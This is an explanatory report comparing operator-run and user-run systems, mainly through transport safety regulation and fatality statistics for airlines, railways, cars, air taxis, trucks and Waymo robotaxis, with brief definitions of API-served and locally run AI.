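# Operator-run and user-run systems: safety, liability and enforcement in transport and in AI

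## What are operator-run and user-run systems?

In an operator-run system, such as an airline or railway, a licensed organisation runs the equipment and is responsible for its safe use. In a user-run system, such as private driving, each user runs the equipment and is responsible for using it safely. Most countries rely on both to move people, so transport offers a long record of what happens when a few companies have a safety duty and when millions of individuals do. The same distinction now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because people use some AI models through a company's computers and run others on their own computers.

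### A flight, a train journey and a car trip

On a domestic airline flight in the United States, passengers have to do little more than obey the crew. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), the airline is responsible for operational control, meaning the authority to start, conduct or end a flight. The airline's pilot in command and its aircraft dispatcher, a licensed specialist on the ground, are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing the flight. After take-off, the dispatcher must follow the flight's progress and tell the crew whatever they need to know for safety. If the dispatcher or the pilot thinks the flight cannot continue safely as planned, the dispatcher must cancel or redispatch it.

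On European railways, a railway undertaking runs the train and an infrastructure manager runs the track and signals. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/798 on railway safety* (2016) requires member states to make both responsible for safe operation and for controlling its risks, "each for its part of the system". The directive does not cover metros or trams. Passengers, again, take no part in running the system.

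In a private car, the driver alone judges whether she is rested enough to drive, whether the tyres are sound, whether the fog is too thick and how fast to go. Traffic law covers most of those judgements, but no second person has to agree before the car pulls out, and nobody monitors the trip from a control room. Regulators call the person or organisation with a given legal safety duty the duty holder. For most of what happens on a car journey, the duty holder is the driver.

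### The operator's chain

A US airline cannot carry paying passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator, has given it an operating certificate. The FAA's *Introduction to Certification* sets out five phases. The applicant requests a meeting, then files a formal application. FAA staff assess the design of the company's operating systems against the rules, then watch those systems at work, including in proving tests with a real aircraft, before issuing the certificate. By statute, the FAA must consider an airline's duty to provide service "with the highest possible degree of safety in the public interest", a far stricter standard than any driving test sets for motorists.

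European train companies go through a similar procedure. To get a certificate, a company must show that it can operate safely in the area where it wants to run trains. The EU's railway agency, or a national safety authority if the company will operate in only one country, may inspect its sites and audit it, and must decide within four months of receiving a complete file. If a national authority later finds that the company no longer meets the conditions, it asks the agency to restrict or revoke the certificate, according to the European Parliament's summary of the directive.

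A company's certificate shows that it was fit when it began operating, and its safety management system covers the years afterwards. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 5—Safety Management Systems* defines this system as a "formal, top-down, organization-wide approach to managing safety risk". The company identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe their effects would be, and puts controls in place. It then collects data on whether the controls work and returns to the analysis if they do not. It must also follow this process before it introduces a new system or revises a procedure. One named person, the accountable executive, controls the money and the staff, signs the safety policy and keeps ultimate responsibility for safety performance. Employees must have a confidential way to report hazards without fear of reprisal. The FAA first imposed these duties on airlines in 2015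 and extended them to air taxis and aircraft makers in 2024, when it contrasted this approach with the older practice of analysing past accidents and correcting their causes.

Much of this involves supervising staff. A European railway must train its staff, maintain their competence and make arrangements for their physical and psychological fitness, while public authorities check that train drivers follow the rules on working and rest time. The railway must also make sure that its contractors control their risks, and write that obligation into their contracts. By contrast, no one else has a legal duty to notice when a private motorist is exhausted.

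The operator's equipment keeps a record as well. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raised the required recording time on new aircraft from two hours to 25. A two-hour recorder overwrites the audio of a near miss if the crew keeps flying for several hours afterward. According to FAA guidance, the rule covers aircraft built for airline use on or after 16 May 2025 and some other aircraft built on or after 2 February 2027.

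The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 830—Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires a company operating an aircraft to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately of any accident. The company must also report certain serious incidents immediately, even if nobody was hurt, including an in-flight fire, a flight-control failure, a crew member too ill to work and an airliner landing on a taxiway. It must preserve the wreckage and recordings, and file a written report within ten days of an accident. "Operator" has a wider meaning in Part 830 than in the phrase "operator-run". It includes anyone who causes or authorises a flight, so the owner of a two-seater has the same duty to report an accident as a major airline.

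The last link is an investigator who works for neither the company nor its regulator. The NTSB, an independent federal agency, investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, determines the probable cause and recommends changes. It investigates only significant events on roads and railways. An EU directive requires every member state to have a body that investigates rail accidents, and defines the purpose of an investigation as prevention. A collision between two private cars more often ends with a police report and an insurer's file.

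### The driver's chain

A private driver has fewer obligations, and most attach to a person or a vehicle. To get a licence, the driver passes a test of knowledge, eyesight and basic skill, usually once in a lifetime. Registration ties a number plate to an owner. Every EU country and nearly every US state require liability insurance, so that people injured by a driver can get some compensation. Traffic law governs conduct on the road, and the police enforce it, mostly after the offence.

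Private driving has no equivalent of the dispatcher, the accountable executive or the confidential reporting channel. Drivers share the physical danger, which an airline's chief executive seldom does, so they don't necessarily have less reason to be careful. But nearly all the checking of a driver's conduct is left to the driver.

### Who makes, who runs and who uses

Making the equipment, running it and using the service are three separate roles. On a flight, the aircraft manufacturer makes the equipment, the airline runs it and the passenger uses the service. A private car also has a separate manufacturer, but the same person runs and uses the car, which makes the system user-run.

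Whether a system is operator-run or user-run depends on who runs it, not on who owns it or what equipment it uses. An airline runs the jets it leases, and someone who hires a car for the weekend runs it although the rental firm owns it. The same car can serve as a family's private transport in the morning and carry a taxi firm's customers at night.

Real systems have more than three parties. The railway directive also lists maintenance firms, vehicle keepers, loaders and the companies that fill tank wagons. Each must control its own risks, but the train company and the infrastructure manager remain responsible for safe operation.

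### Why roads are a mixed system

Car makers have safety duties too, though in the United States the federal ones are fairly recent. The National Safety Council estimated that car accidents killed 49,000 people in 1965. That year, the consumer activist Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked manufacturers for putting style ahead of safety. General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors responded by blaming bad drivers and bad roads. Still, the Senate passed its vehicle safety bill by 76 votes to 0 and the House by 371 to 0, according to the University of Delaware's history of the law, and President Johnson signed it in September 1966. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst describe the law as the car industry's first experience of federal safety regulation.

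The 1966 law gave manufacturers two main duties, to build vehicles that meet federal safety standards and to remedy any safety defect found later. No inspector approves a new model before sale, whereas an FAA team approves a new airline. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which administers the law, told a builder of tow-truck bodies who wrote to it in November 1971 that it does not "approve" vehicles and that certifying them is the manufacturer's job. The NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls* explains that the manufacturer must notify owners of a defect and offer a repair, a replacement or a refund. According to the booklet, more than 390 million vehicles have been recalled since 1966.

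Even after a recall, a car's repair depends on its owner bringing it in. The largest recall covered more than 63 million airbags made by the Japanese company Takata. Years after the 2015 recall order, nearly 16 million of those airbags were still in cars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*. By contrast, an airline with a defective part can ground its fleet and have its own mechanics do the repairs.

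Mashaw and Harfst cite a federal survey of 5,471 crashes, published in 2008, which attributed 130 of them (2.4%) to the condition of the vehicle and about 95% to driver error or the roadway. These figures only partly support the manufacturers' case in 1966, because a maker's duties can also reduce injuries in crashes that the vehicle didn't cause. A seat belt protects a driver who caused her own crash, and many federal standards aim to provide that kind of protection. The figures are stronger evidence against recalls, which Mashaw and Harfst regard as having no proven effect on safety across the system.

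Public opposition soon limited what the law could require of carmakers. Many 1974 model-year cars had an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the driver buckled up. Safety advocates estimated that interlocks might save ten thousand lives a year. Motorists hated them and complained to Congress in large numbers, and Congress prohibited regulators from requiring interlocks or belt buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds. Buckling up was again left to the driver, and most states later made it a legal duty.

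### Cases in between

Many forms of transport fall between the airline and the family car. The table shows the US position, from most operator-run to most user-run.

| Case | Permission needed | Who supervises the person at the controls | Who investigates an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Airline certificate | The company, under a full safety management system | NTSB, every time |
| Air taxi | Air taxi certificate | The company, with a safety management system due by May 2027 | NTSB, every time |
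| Bus company or lorry fleet | Carrier registration and commercial driving licences | The company | Police; NTSB for significant events |
| Private pilot | Pilot's certificate | Nobody, as a rule | NTSB, every time |
| Private driver | Driving licence | Nobody | Police; NTSB for significant events |

The FAA's *14 CFR Part 135 Certification Process* describes a separate five-phase procedure for air taxi firms. Until March 1997, scheduled carriers could fly aircraft with 30 seats or fewer under the commuter and air taxi rules. Since then, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Distribution of Transportation Fatalities by Mode*, those rules have covered scheduled service only on aircraft with fewer than ten seats, and larger commuter aircraft have counted as airliners.

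In an organisation, one person can check another, and some safety duties make sense only where that is possible. If a single pilot does everything in an air taxi business, the Code of Federal Regulations exempts the business from several parts of the safety management system, including the confidential reporting channel and the appointment of safety managers.

Bus companies and truck fleets have people who can check one another. The company hires the drivers, sets their schedules and maintains the vehicles. Federal regulators were already overseeing trucks and buses before 1966. But the company's drivers share the road with everyone else.

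Private pilots are the oddest case because they are supervised about as lightly as drivers before an accident but face the same federal investigators as an airline after one. They belong to general aviation, which is civil flying other than airline and charter service. According to the FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025), general aviation accounts for more than 275,000 aircraft, over 90% of those on the US register. A joint committee of the FAA and the industry has drawn up 46 safety improvements for this group and promotes their voluntary adoption.

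### What accountability means

Three narrow tests are more useful than asking whether a system is accountable, because evidence can settle each of them. People often call a system accountable when they mean only that they know whom to blame.

- **Prevention:** how many people does the system kill or injure for a given amount of travel? The usual unit is the passenger-mile, one person carried one mile.
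- **Payment:** do the victims recover what they lost, and from whom?
- **Enforcement:** can an authority identify the duty holder, prove a breach and impose a penalty that counts?

A system can pass one test and fail another. An airline with excellent insurance and poor maintenance would compensate its victims but keep having accidents. A driver whose car has a number plate is easy to trace but may have no money to pay compensation. Regulators knew exactly which companies were responsible for repairing cars with Takata airbags, yet millions of those cars went unrepaired. The law also separates these matters. The European Union assigns responsibility for safe rail operation "without prejudice to civil liability", so national law determines who compensates whom.

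### The AI terms

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numerical parameters that its developer sets by training it. API-served AI runs on the computers of a provider, the company that decides who may use the model and how. Users reach it over a network interface, or API. Locally run AI runs on hardware that the user controls, so the user's requests do not pass through a provider. It usually uses an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify. The term "open-weight" refers to what the developer released, not where the model runs. A cloud company can run the same published weights for paying customers. This arrangement is known as a hosted open model and falls between API-served and locally run AI.

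## Which kind of transport kills fewer people?

Per mile travelled, people die far less often on airliners, trains and buses than in cars. *Comparing the Fatality Risks in United States Transportation Across Modes* (Savage, 2013) compares passenger deaths from 2000 to 2009. Over the same distance, someone in a car or light truck was 17 times as likely to die as a train passenger, 67 times as likely as a bus passenger and 112 times as likely as an airline passenger.

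The table compares his rates with later American figures from USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?*, which compiles government statistics, and European figures from the International Railway Safety Council's *Safety Statistics*. The figures are deaths per billion passenger-miles, except in the column that uses the European unit, passenger-kilometres.

| Mode | US, 2000–2009 (Savage) | US, 2023 (USAFacts) | EU, 2019, per billion passenger-km (International Railway Safety Council) | EU, 2019, converted to passenger-miles |
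|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 212.57 | 306 | 36.41 | 58.6 |
| Car (US: car or light truck) | 7.28 | 5.3 | 2.52 | 4.1 |
| Mainline train | 0.43 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Bus | 0.11 | 0.9 (public transit, 2024) | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Airline | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

In every column, each operator-run mode has a lower death rate than the car, usually by a factor of ten or more. The order among trains, buses and airliners is much less certain, because so few of their passengers die. The American rail figure for 2023 is based on one death, and the airline figure for that year on 20. The airline figure also includes air taxis, which accounted for 72% of US air travel deaths between 2003 and 2023.

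The American bus rate appears to jump mostly because the two figures cover different kinds of buses. Savage counted school, intercity, charter and city buses, while the 2024 figure covers only public transit. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics also cautions that official rail and transit totals include deaths such as falls in stations, but the airline total excludes comparable deaths at airports. This may make trains and transit look more dangerous than they are.

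Two other figures fit the pattern less well. Local ferries, which are operator-run, had a death rate of 3.17 in the decade Savage studied, a little under half the car's, although only 11 passengers died. Public transit buses have a higher injury rate than cars, with 54.3 injuries per 100 million passenger-miles in 2024 against 42.2 for cars and light trucks in 2023, according to USAFacts. Deaths are a more reliable basis for comparison because agencies record them more consistently, but a low death rate doesn't guarantee a low injury rate.

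The most recent annual counts show the same difference in scale. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads that year, about 100 a day. IATA, the international airlines' trade association, counted 394 deaths on board worldwide in 2025, from eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights. Two crashes, Air India flight 171 and PSA Airlines flight 5342, caused more than three-quarters of those deaths.

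Safety also varies greatly among operator-run systems. Over the five years to 2025, IATA recorded 9.37 accidents per million flights among African airlines and 0.18 among North Asian airlines. European railways all work under the same safety directive, but their death rates differ at least tenfold between the best and worst countries, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Report on Railway Safety and Interoperability in the EU 2024* (2024).

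### Vehicle-miles and passenger-miles

NHTSA's headline rate for 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles, the second lowest on record. This rate is not directly comparable with the figures in the table. A car that carries three people for ten miles adds ten vehicle-miles but thirty passenger-miles, and NHTSA's count of deaths includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as well as people in cars.

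The figures for 2023 show how much this matters. NHTSA gives a rate of 1.26 per 100 million vehicle-miles for that year, and USAFacts gives 0.53 per 100 million passenger-miles for people in cars and light trucks. Two steps lead from one to the other:

- NHTSA's 41,025 deaths, at a rate of 1.26, imply about 3.26 trillion vehicle-miles. About 25,000 of the dead were in cars or light trucks. Counting only them lowers the rate to 0.77.
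- Those 25,000 people died over about 4.72 trillion passenger-miles, a total that follows from the USAFacts injury count and injury rate. Dividing by passenger-miles instead of vehicle-miles lowers the rate again, to 0.53.

Flying is about 180 times safer than driving when both death rates are measured per passenger-mile. Dividing driving's rate per vehicle-mile, 1.26, by the airlines' rate per passenger-mile, 0.003, gives 420, which is too high. Comparing driving's rate per passenger-mile with the airlines' rate per aircraft-mile would be a worse mistake. On an aircraft with 100 people aboard, the death rate per aircraft-mile is 100 times the rate per passenger-mile, so the airlines' 0.003 would become 0.3 and most of their apparent advantage would disappear.

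Official tables make it easy to compare modes wrongly. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Fatality Rates by Mode* lists road deaths per vehicle-mile, pedestrian and cyclist deaths per head of population, and airline deaths per flight hour in adjacent columns. Each rate is a sensible measure of its own mode, but nobody can rank the modes from them because the units differ.

### Risk per trip and per hour

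Even comparing deaths per passenger-mile favours aircraft. The Journalist's Resource's *Transportation safety over time* notes in its summary of Savage's paper that most of the danger in a flight comes at take-off and landing. A long flight is therefore hardly more dangerous than a short one, and dividing by distance spreads that fixed risk over hundreds of miles.

Savage's data can also be used to calculate deaths per boarding. From 2000 to 2009, US airlines boarded passengers 7.02 billion times and 474 passengers died, which is one death for every 14.8 million boardings. Cars had 7.28 deaths per billion passenger-miles, 112 times the airline rate per mile. At that rate, driving about nine miles carries the same risk as taking one flight, and a shorter drive is safer than a flight.

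Flying is still safer than driving when the journeys are the same length, as they are for a traveller choosing between the two. On a 300-mile journey, the average risk of death is about 2.2 in a million by car and 0.07 in a million by non-stop flight, so driving is roughly 32 times as risky. Changing planes would halve that ratio. The count per trip is more useful for comparing, for example, the risk in a year of commuting with the risk in a year of holidays abroad.

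Trains are also safer than cars per trip. In 2024, EU residents and visitors made about 8.45 billion rail journeys covering 443 billion passenger-kilometres, excluding Belgium, according to Railway Pro's *Europe is traveling more by train, but freight remains on the road*, an average of 52 kilometres per journey. The European Union Agency for Railways puts the average risk for train passengers between 2012 and 2021 at 0.077 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres. At that rate, an average train journey carries about the same risk as 1.6 kilometres in a car. Aircraft had almost the same rate per kilometre as trains, but flights are much longer, so trains are much safer than planes per trip.

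To compare deaths per hour of travel, suppose that cars and buses average 30 miles an hour, trains 50 and airliners 400. Savage's rates then become about 3 deaths per billion hours by bus, 22 by train, 26 by air and 218 by car. The airliner drops from first place to third. The car stays last, but the gap between it and the airliner shrinks to a factor of eight. Different assumed speeds would change these numbers and could easily swap the train and the airliner, but no plausible speeds would move the car out of last place.

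### How much one crash can change

Deaths on operator-run systems can vary widely from year to year, which an average can hide. Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025) records 16 passenger deaths on EU railways in 2024. There were 97 in 2013, of whom 79 died in one derailment at Santiago de Compostela in Spain, and 54 in 2023, of whom 49 died in Greece, where two trains collided at Tempi. Road deaths rarely vary this much, because they come from tens of thousands of separate crashes.

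Spain had two disasters of this kind in 2026. In January, a collision between high-speed trains at Adamuz in Andalusia killed 46 people (Cochino, 2026, *Acum doar 9 luni, un alt accident cu trenuri de mare viteză*). On 28 October, one train ran into the back of another in central Spain, killing at least 68 (Kent, 2026, *What caused the deadly train crash in Spain?*). *De referente mundial a reunir el 73% de las muertes* (El Español, 2026) identified 158 deaths in accidents on high-speed lines, 115 of them in Spain, whose network had until then been a model for other countries.

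The EU's official reporting does not yet reflect the latest accidents. The director of the European Union Agency for Railways introduced its 2026 safety report in June, in *Progress on safety and interoperability* (2026). She wrote that both accidents and deaths had fallen over the long term, and acknowledged Adamuz as an event close to or outside the period the report covered. The October collision happened four months later.

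Trains remain safer than cars even after the 114 deaths in these two crashes. If Europeans travel as far by train in 2026 as they did in 2024, the crashes alone amount to 0.26 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres. That is about seven times the total rail passenger death rate for 2024, but only a tenth of the rate for car occupants. Spread over a decade, the two crashes would raise the long-run rail rate by about a third, from 0.077 to 0.10. A year this bad might, however, change whether trains or planes rank as safer.

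### Who dies

Passengers on trains and airliners can do almost nothing about their own risk. Experts think a badly welded rail and sinking ground probably caused the Adamuz train crash, according to Euronews' *A bad weld and sinking ground likely cause of Spanish train crash* (2026). Passengers could not have protected themselves by being more careful.

A driver's risk depends much more on the driver. The Journalist's Resource, citing Savage's paper, reports that about half of the people who died in cars and light trucks were not using a seat belt or child seat, that alcohol played a part in about a third of road deaths, and that men were three times as likely to die on the road as women. More than half of the deaths in cars and light trucks were in crashes that involved no other vehicle. The average for user-run transport combines people who run very different risks, partly by choice, so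 a sober driver who wears a seat belt faces a lower risk than the table suggests, although she still shares the road with drunk or careless drivers.

The passenger rates also leave out most of the people trains kill. Of the 750 people who died in EU railway accidents in 2024, 492 (65.6%) were on the tracks without permission and 191 (25.5%) were using level crossings, according to Eurostat. Passengers made up 2.1%. The pattern is similar in the United States, where the National Safety Council's *Railroad Deaths and Injuries* counts 954 deaths in 2022, including 651 trespassers and seven passengers.

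Suicides are a separate category. Eurostat reports 2,357 on EU railways in 2024, three times the number of accidental deaths. It can be difficult to tell a suicide from an accident, because investigators may have only a body on the line and no witness. In Savage's decade, an average of 490 people a year died on American railways away from crossings, and perhaps 85 to 110 of those deaths were suicides.

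Attributing all 750 accidental deaths to passenger travel would raise the EU railways' 2024 death rate from about 0.04 to 1.7 per billion passenger-kilometres, two-thirds of the rate for car occupants. This comparison overstates rail's risk relative to cars, because freight trains also hit people and the car rate leaves out pedestrians and cyclists. Counting everyone killed on American roads raises their 2023 rate from 5.3 to about 8.7 per billion passenger-miles, an increase of about two-thirds, whereas the same adjustment multiplies the EU rail rate by nearly fifty.

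So railways are extremely safe for their passengers and only moderately safe for everyone else. They still kill far fewer people in total than roads do. The European Commission's *Road safety statistics for 2025 confirm drop in EU road deaths* (2026) gives a final figure of 19,350 road deaths for 2025. Some deaths involve both systems. If someone dies when a train hits a car on a public crossing in the United States, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics leaves the death out of the railway's share of the national total because it assumes the highway figures already include it.

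### Trends since 1975

Savage also followed each mode from 1975 to 2010. He separated accidents that a railway could prevent by itself from those that depended on what other people did.

| US measure | 1975 | 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fatal accidents per million departures (five-year average) | 0.82 | 0.06 (2008) | −93% |
| Train collisions and derailments per million train-miles | 9.71 | 2.03 | −79% |
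| Crossing users killed per billion train-miles | 1,228 | 370 | −70% |
| Road deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles | 3.35 | 1.11 | −67% |
| Railway employees killed on duty per billion hours worked | 107 | 46 | −57% |
| Trespassers killed by trains, per billion train-miles | 572 | 641 | +12% |

The largest improvements came where operators had the most control, in flying airliners and running trains. Railways share control of level crossings with car drivers, and deaths there fell at about the same pace as road deaths. Railways have the least control over people who walk on the line, whose death rate is the only one in the table that rose.

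The rise in trespasser deaths depends partly on the denominator. The annual number hardly changed, from 432 to 451, while the population grew by more than 40%. Deaths per head therefore fell by 27%, though this is a much smaller improvement than any other in the table.

These trends support only limited conclusions. Road deaths per mile fell by two-thirds with no operator in charge, so other things, such as better cars, can also save many lives. The figure for railway employees does not fit the pattern well. A railway controls its own workplaces more closely than its crossings, yet the death rate among its staff fell by less. The European Union Agency for Railways found no clear recent progress on worker deaths, with close to 30 workers killed in most years.

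European accident trends since 2010 show the opposite pattern. The agency separates collisions, derailments and fires, which are mainly the railway's own responsibility, from accidents that involve trespassers and crossing users. Nearly all the improvement up to 2020 was in accidents involving these outsiders, while the railways' own accidents stayed roughly level and then rose slightly. The agency doesn't attribute all of the fall in trespasser deaths and suicides to the infrastructure managers, because suicide was also declining in the general population. The European pattern may differ from the American one because European railways had already made the easier improvements to their own operations by 2010. The American evidence supports the modest conclusion that operators cut deaths most where they controlled the causes and had plenty of room to improve.

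American roads have become almost no safer since Savage's study ended. They had 1.11 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2010, and the rate rose to 1.38 in 2021 before falling to 1.10 in 2025. Airlines worldwide kept getting safer over much of that time. According to IATA, they had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016, and one for every 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025.

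## Are operators safer on the same roads and in the same sky?

Trains and cars differ in much more than who is responsible for safety. A train runs on its own track, with signals that keep other trains away, while a car shares the road with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers. They also differ in speed, equipment and driver training. Any of these differences could explain part of the train's lower death rate, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of having an operator.

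A better test would change only the duty holder and keep the vehicle, route and traffic the same. Nobody has run that experiment, but a few comparisons come closer to it than comparing trains with cars. Airlines, air taxis and private pilots fly in the same sky, and buses and trucks use the same roads as private cars. Since 2020, the American company Waymo has also carried the public in driverless taxis through ordinary city traffic.

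### Airlines, air taxis and private flying

American accident statistics cover airlines, air taxis and general aviation separately. The NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* also separate scheduled air taxi flights ("commuter" flights) from on-demand ones. The usual measure for all three categories is accidents per 100,000 flight hours.

The table gives rates for 2019, combining figures from AVweb's *Accidents Edge Up in 2019* and the NTSB's *U.S. Civil Aviation Fatalities and Flight Activity Decreased in 2020*.

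| Type of flying, 2019 | Flight hours | Accidents per 100,000 hours | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter air taxi | 0.4 million | 2.17 | 0.24 (one accident) |
| On-demand air taxi | 3.8 million | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| General aviation | 21.8 million | 5.6 | 1.06 |

Scheduled airlines have a far lower fatal accident rate than general aviation. In 2024, scheduled US airlines had no fatal accidents, while general aviation had 0.721 per 100,000 hours, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*. The airlines' run without a fatal accident ended in January 2025, when PSA flight 5342 crashed. But US airlines flew 19.8 million hours in 2019, and one fatal accident in that many hours would be a rate of only 0.005 per 100,000.

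On these figures, private flying had about three times the fatal accident rate of on-demand air taxis, and air taxis had about 60 times the rate of an airline industry with one fatal accident a year. The air taxi rate is unstable because it is based on about a dozen fatal accidents, and in 2018 it was only 0.182. Even at that lower rate, air taxis had about 36 times as many fatal accidents per hour as the airlines. AVweb's *NATA* describes an older report by the transport department's inspector general that put the ratio at 50.

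Having a licensed operator does not by itself make flying safe. Air taxi firms, like airlines, hold operating certificates and answer for the safety of their flights, but their safety record is much worse. Air taxis accounted for most deaths in US air travel from 2003 to 2023 and scheduled flights for 23%, according to USAFacts, although airlines fly about five times as many hours.

One explanation is that operators have different duties. The NTSB's *Safety and Industry Data Improvements for Part 135 Operations* (2024) reviewed 116 fatal and 460 non-fatal air taxi accidents between 2010 and 2022. About 1,850 firms held air taxi certificates in 2024, and about 550 of them relied on a single pilot or a single captain. These small firms face the lightest rules and the least oversight. Air taxi firms in general did not have to employ licensed dispatchers or monitor flight data for unsafe flying,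 and they are only now adopting safety management systems.

Twelve of the 576 accidents, with 45 deaths, involved failures in controlling or tracking a flight, which the NTSB thinks licensed dispatchers could address. Another five, with 11 deaths, involved badly loaded single-engine aircraft, for which the rules did not require a written record of the load. These cases are good evidence that particular duties save lives, but they are a small share of the accidents, so dispatchers and load records would not close most of the safety gap with the airlines.

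The other explanation is that air taxis do more dangerous work. Air ambulances fly at any hour and in bad weather, sometimes to places where no aircraft normally lands. In Alaska, small operators serve settlements that lack the weather reports and radio coverage needed for flying on instruments. According to the NTSB's *Summary of US Civil Aviation Accidents for Calendar Year 2017*, airlines normally use controlled airspace and airports with proper weather, maintenance and equipment support. The charter industry's trade association made the same objection to the inspector general's ratio, calling it "apples and oranges". Short flights also look worse per hour because they include more take-offs and landings in that time.

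A comparison among air taxi firms could help separate the two explanations. If one-pilot firms crashed much more often than larger firms doing similar work, supervision would be a likely cause of the difference. The NTSB could not make that comparison because the FAA does not estimate flight hours for each class of firm. The NTSB has asked the FAA to start doing so.

Private flying has meanwhile become safer without operators. The FAA reports that the fatal accident rate for general aviation fell from 0.95 per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal 2019 to an estimated 0.68 in fiscal 2024, when 195 fatal accidents killed 337 people. By late August, the provisional estimate for fiscal 2026 was 0.52, according to General Aviation News' *General Aviation Fatal Accident Rate Drops So Far in 2026* (2026).

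The FAA's rates are slightly lower than the NTSB's, probably because the FAA's cover more than private flying. The FAA counted 243 fatal accidents in fiscal 2019, a rate of 0.95 per 100,000 flight hours. That works out to 25.6 million hours, which matches the NTSB's combined hours for general aviation and on-demand air taxis.

Some of the help for private pilots has come from government. The FAA runs cameras that show the current weather at airports and mountain passes, so private pilots, who don't have an airline dispatcher to warn them about storms, can at least look for bad weather themselves before taking off. The FAA credits the cameras with an 85% reduction in weather-related accidents in Alaska between 2007 and 2014.

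### Buses and trucks

Per mile, bus passengers die less often than people in cars on the same roads, but they are injured more often. In 2024, the death rate for US transit buses was about a sixth of the rate for cars, though it is based on only about 12 deaths. According to USAFacts, buses account for 90% of passenger injuries on public transport and 32% of the deaths. Passengers who stand, or sit without a seat belt, may fall when a bus brakes hard, but the bus's weight and low speed in town protect them from the worst crashes.

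A bus company's supervision of its drivers and vehicles may save lives too. The passenger death rate cannot show how many, because a bus would protect its passengers better than a car even without that supervision.

Truck companies have similar duties, but large trucks have a worse safety record than the average vehicle. In 2008, crashes involving large trucks killed 1.87 people in the United States for every 100 million miles the trucks drove, compared with 1.26 for all vehicles. On those figures, a professional driver with an employer is involved in about 50% more deaths per mile than the average motorist.

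Weight explains much of this. A fully loaded truck can weigh twenty times as much as a car, and most of the people who die in truck crashes are outside the truck. Weight also makes the bus and truck rates hard to compare, because the bus rate counts only people inside the bus, whom its weight protects, while the truck rate counts everyone, including people hit by the truck.

The truck rate also includes deaths in crashes that truck drivers did not cause, such as when a car crosses the centre line and hits a truck head-on. The two rates count deaths differently, too. Waymo explains the general problem on its safety data page, using the 5.9 million crashes that US police recorded in 2022, which involved 10.5 million vehicles. The national rate was 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and the second figure is the right benchmark for assessing one type of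 vehicle.

The same correction matters for trucks. The truck rate divides all deaths in truck crashes by the miles driven by trucks alone. The all-vehicle rate counts a death in a two-car collision once but includes the miles driven by both cars. If fatal crashes involve 1.5 vehicles on average, an all-vehicle rate calculated like the truck rate would be about 1.89, and trucks would no longer appear more dangerous.

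That still leaves trucks no safer than other vehicles, despite their licensed drivers and regulated hours. Equal death rates could mean that truck drivers crash less often but in much heavier vehicles, or that they drive more of their miles on motorways, where every kind of vehicle is safer. Many haulage firms also barely function as operators. When the owner is the only driver, nobody else can tell him that he is too tired to work, just as nobody supervises the pilot of a one-person air taxi firm.

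### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's robotaxis are the closest thing to a test of operator-run driving on ordinary streets. The company runs the cars, decides where and in what conditions they may drive, and employs remote staff whom a car can signal for help in unusual situations. Like airline passengers, the riders don't control the vehicle.

Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, about 100 million of them in the previous six months. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, it reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer that set off an airbag, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The last figure means about three such crashes, compared with the 58 the company would have expected from human drivers.

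The reduction varies by type of crash. At human rates, the cars would have been in about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but they were in 15. The drop was much smaller for rear-end collisions, from an expected 169 to 88. A careful driver can avoid most collisions at a junction but has less control over being hit from behind.

These percentages depend on the human benchmark, which Waymo builds in several steps:

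- It takes police crash records and estimates of miles driven for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.
- For injury crashes, it raises the police count to allow for the 32% that federal researchers estimate nobody reports.
- It then gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because dense city streets have more crashes per mile than suburbs.

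Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark for injury crashes would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would still be about 74%, down from 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries. Its researchers described the method in a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million driverless miles, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The current figures apply the same method to nearly five times the distance.

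The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, has since made its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA for automated vehicles. These reports include scrapes that motorists would not report to the police, so the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies, they counted 159 as reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

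Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The researchers' judgements about which crashes were reportable were subjective, but they match police involvement reasonably well. The reports mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes judged reportable and 16% of the rest.

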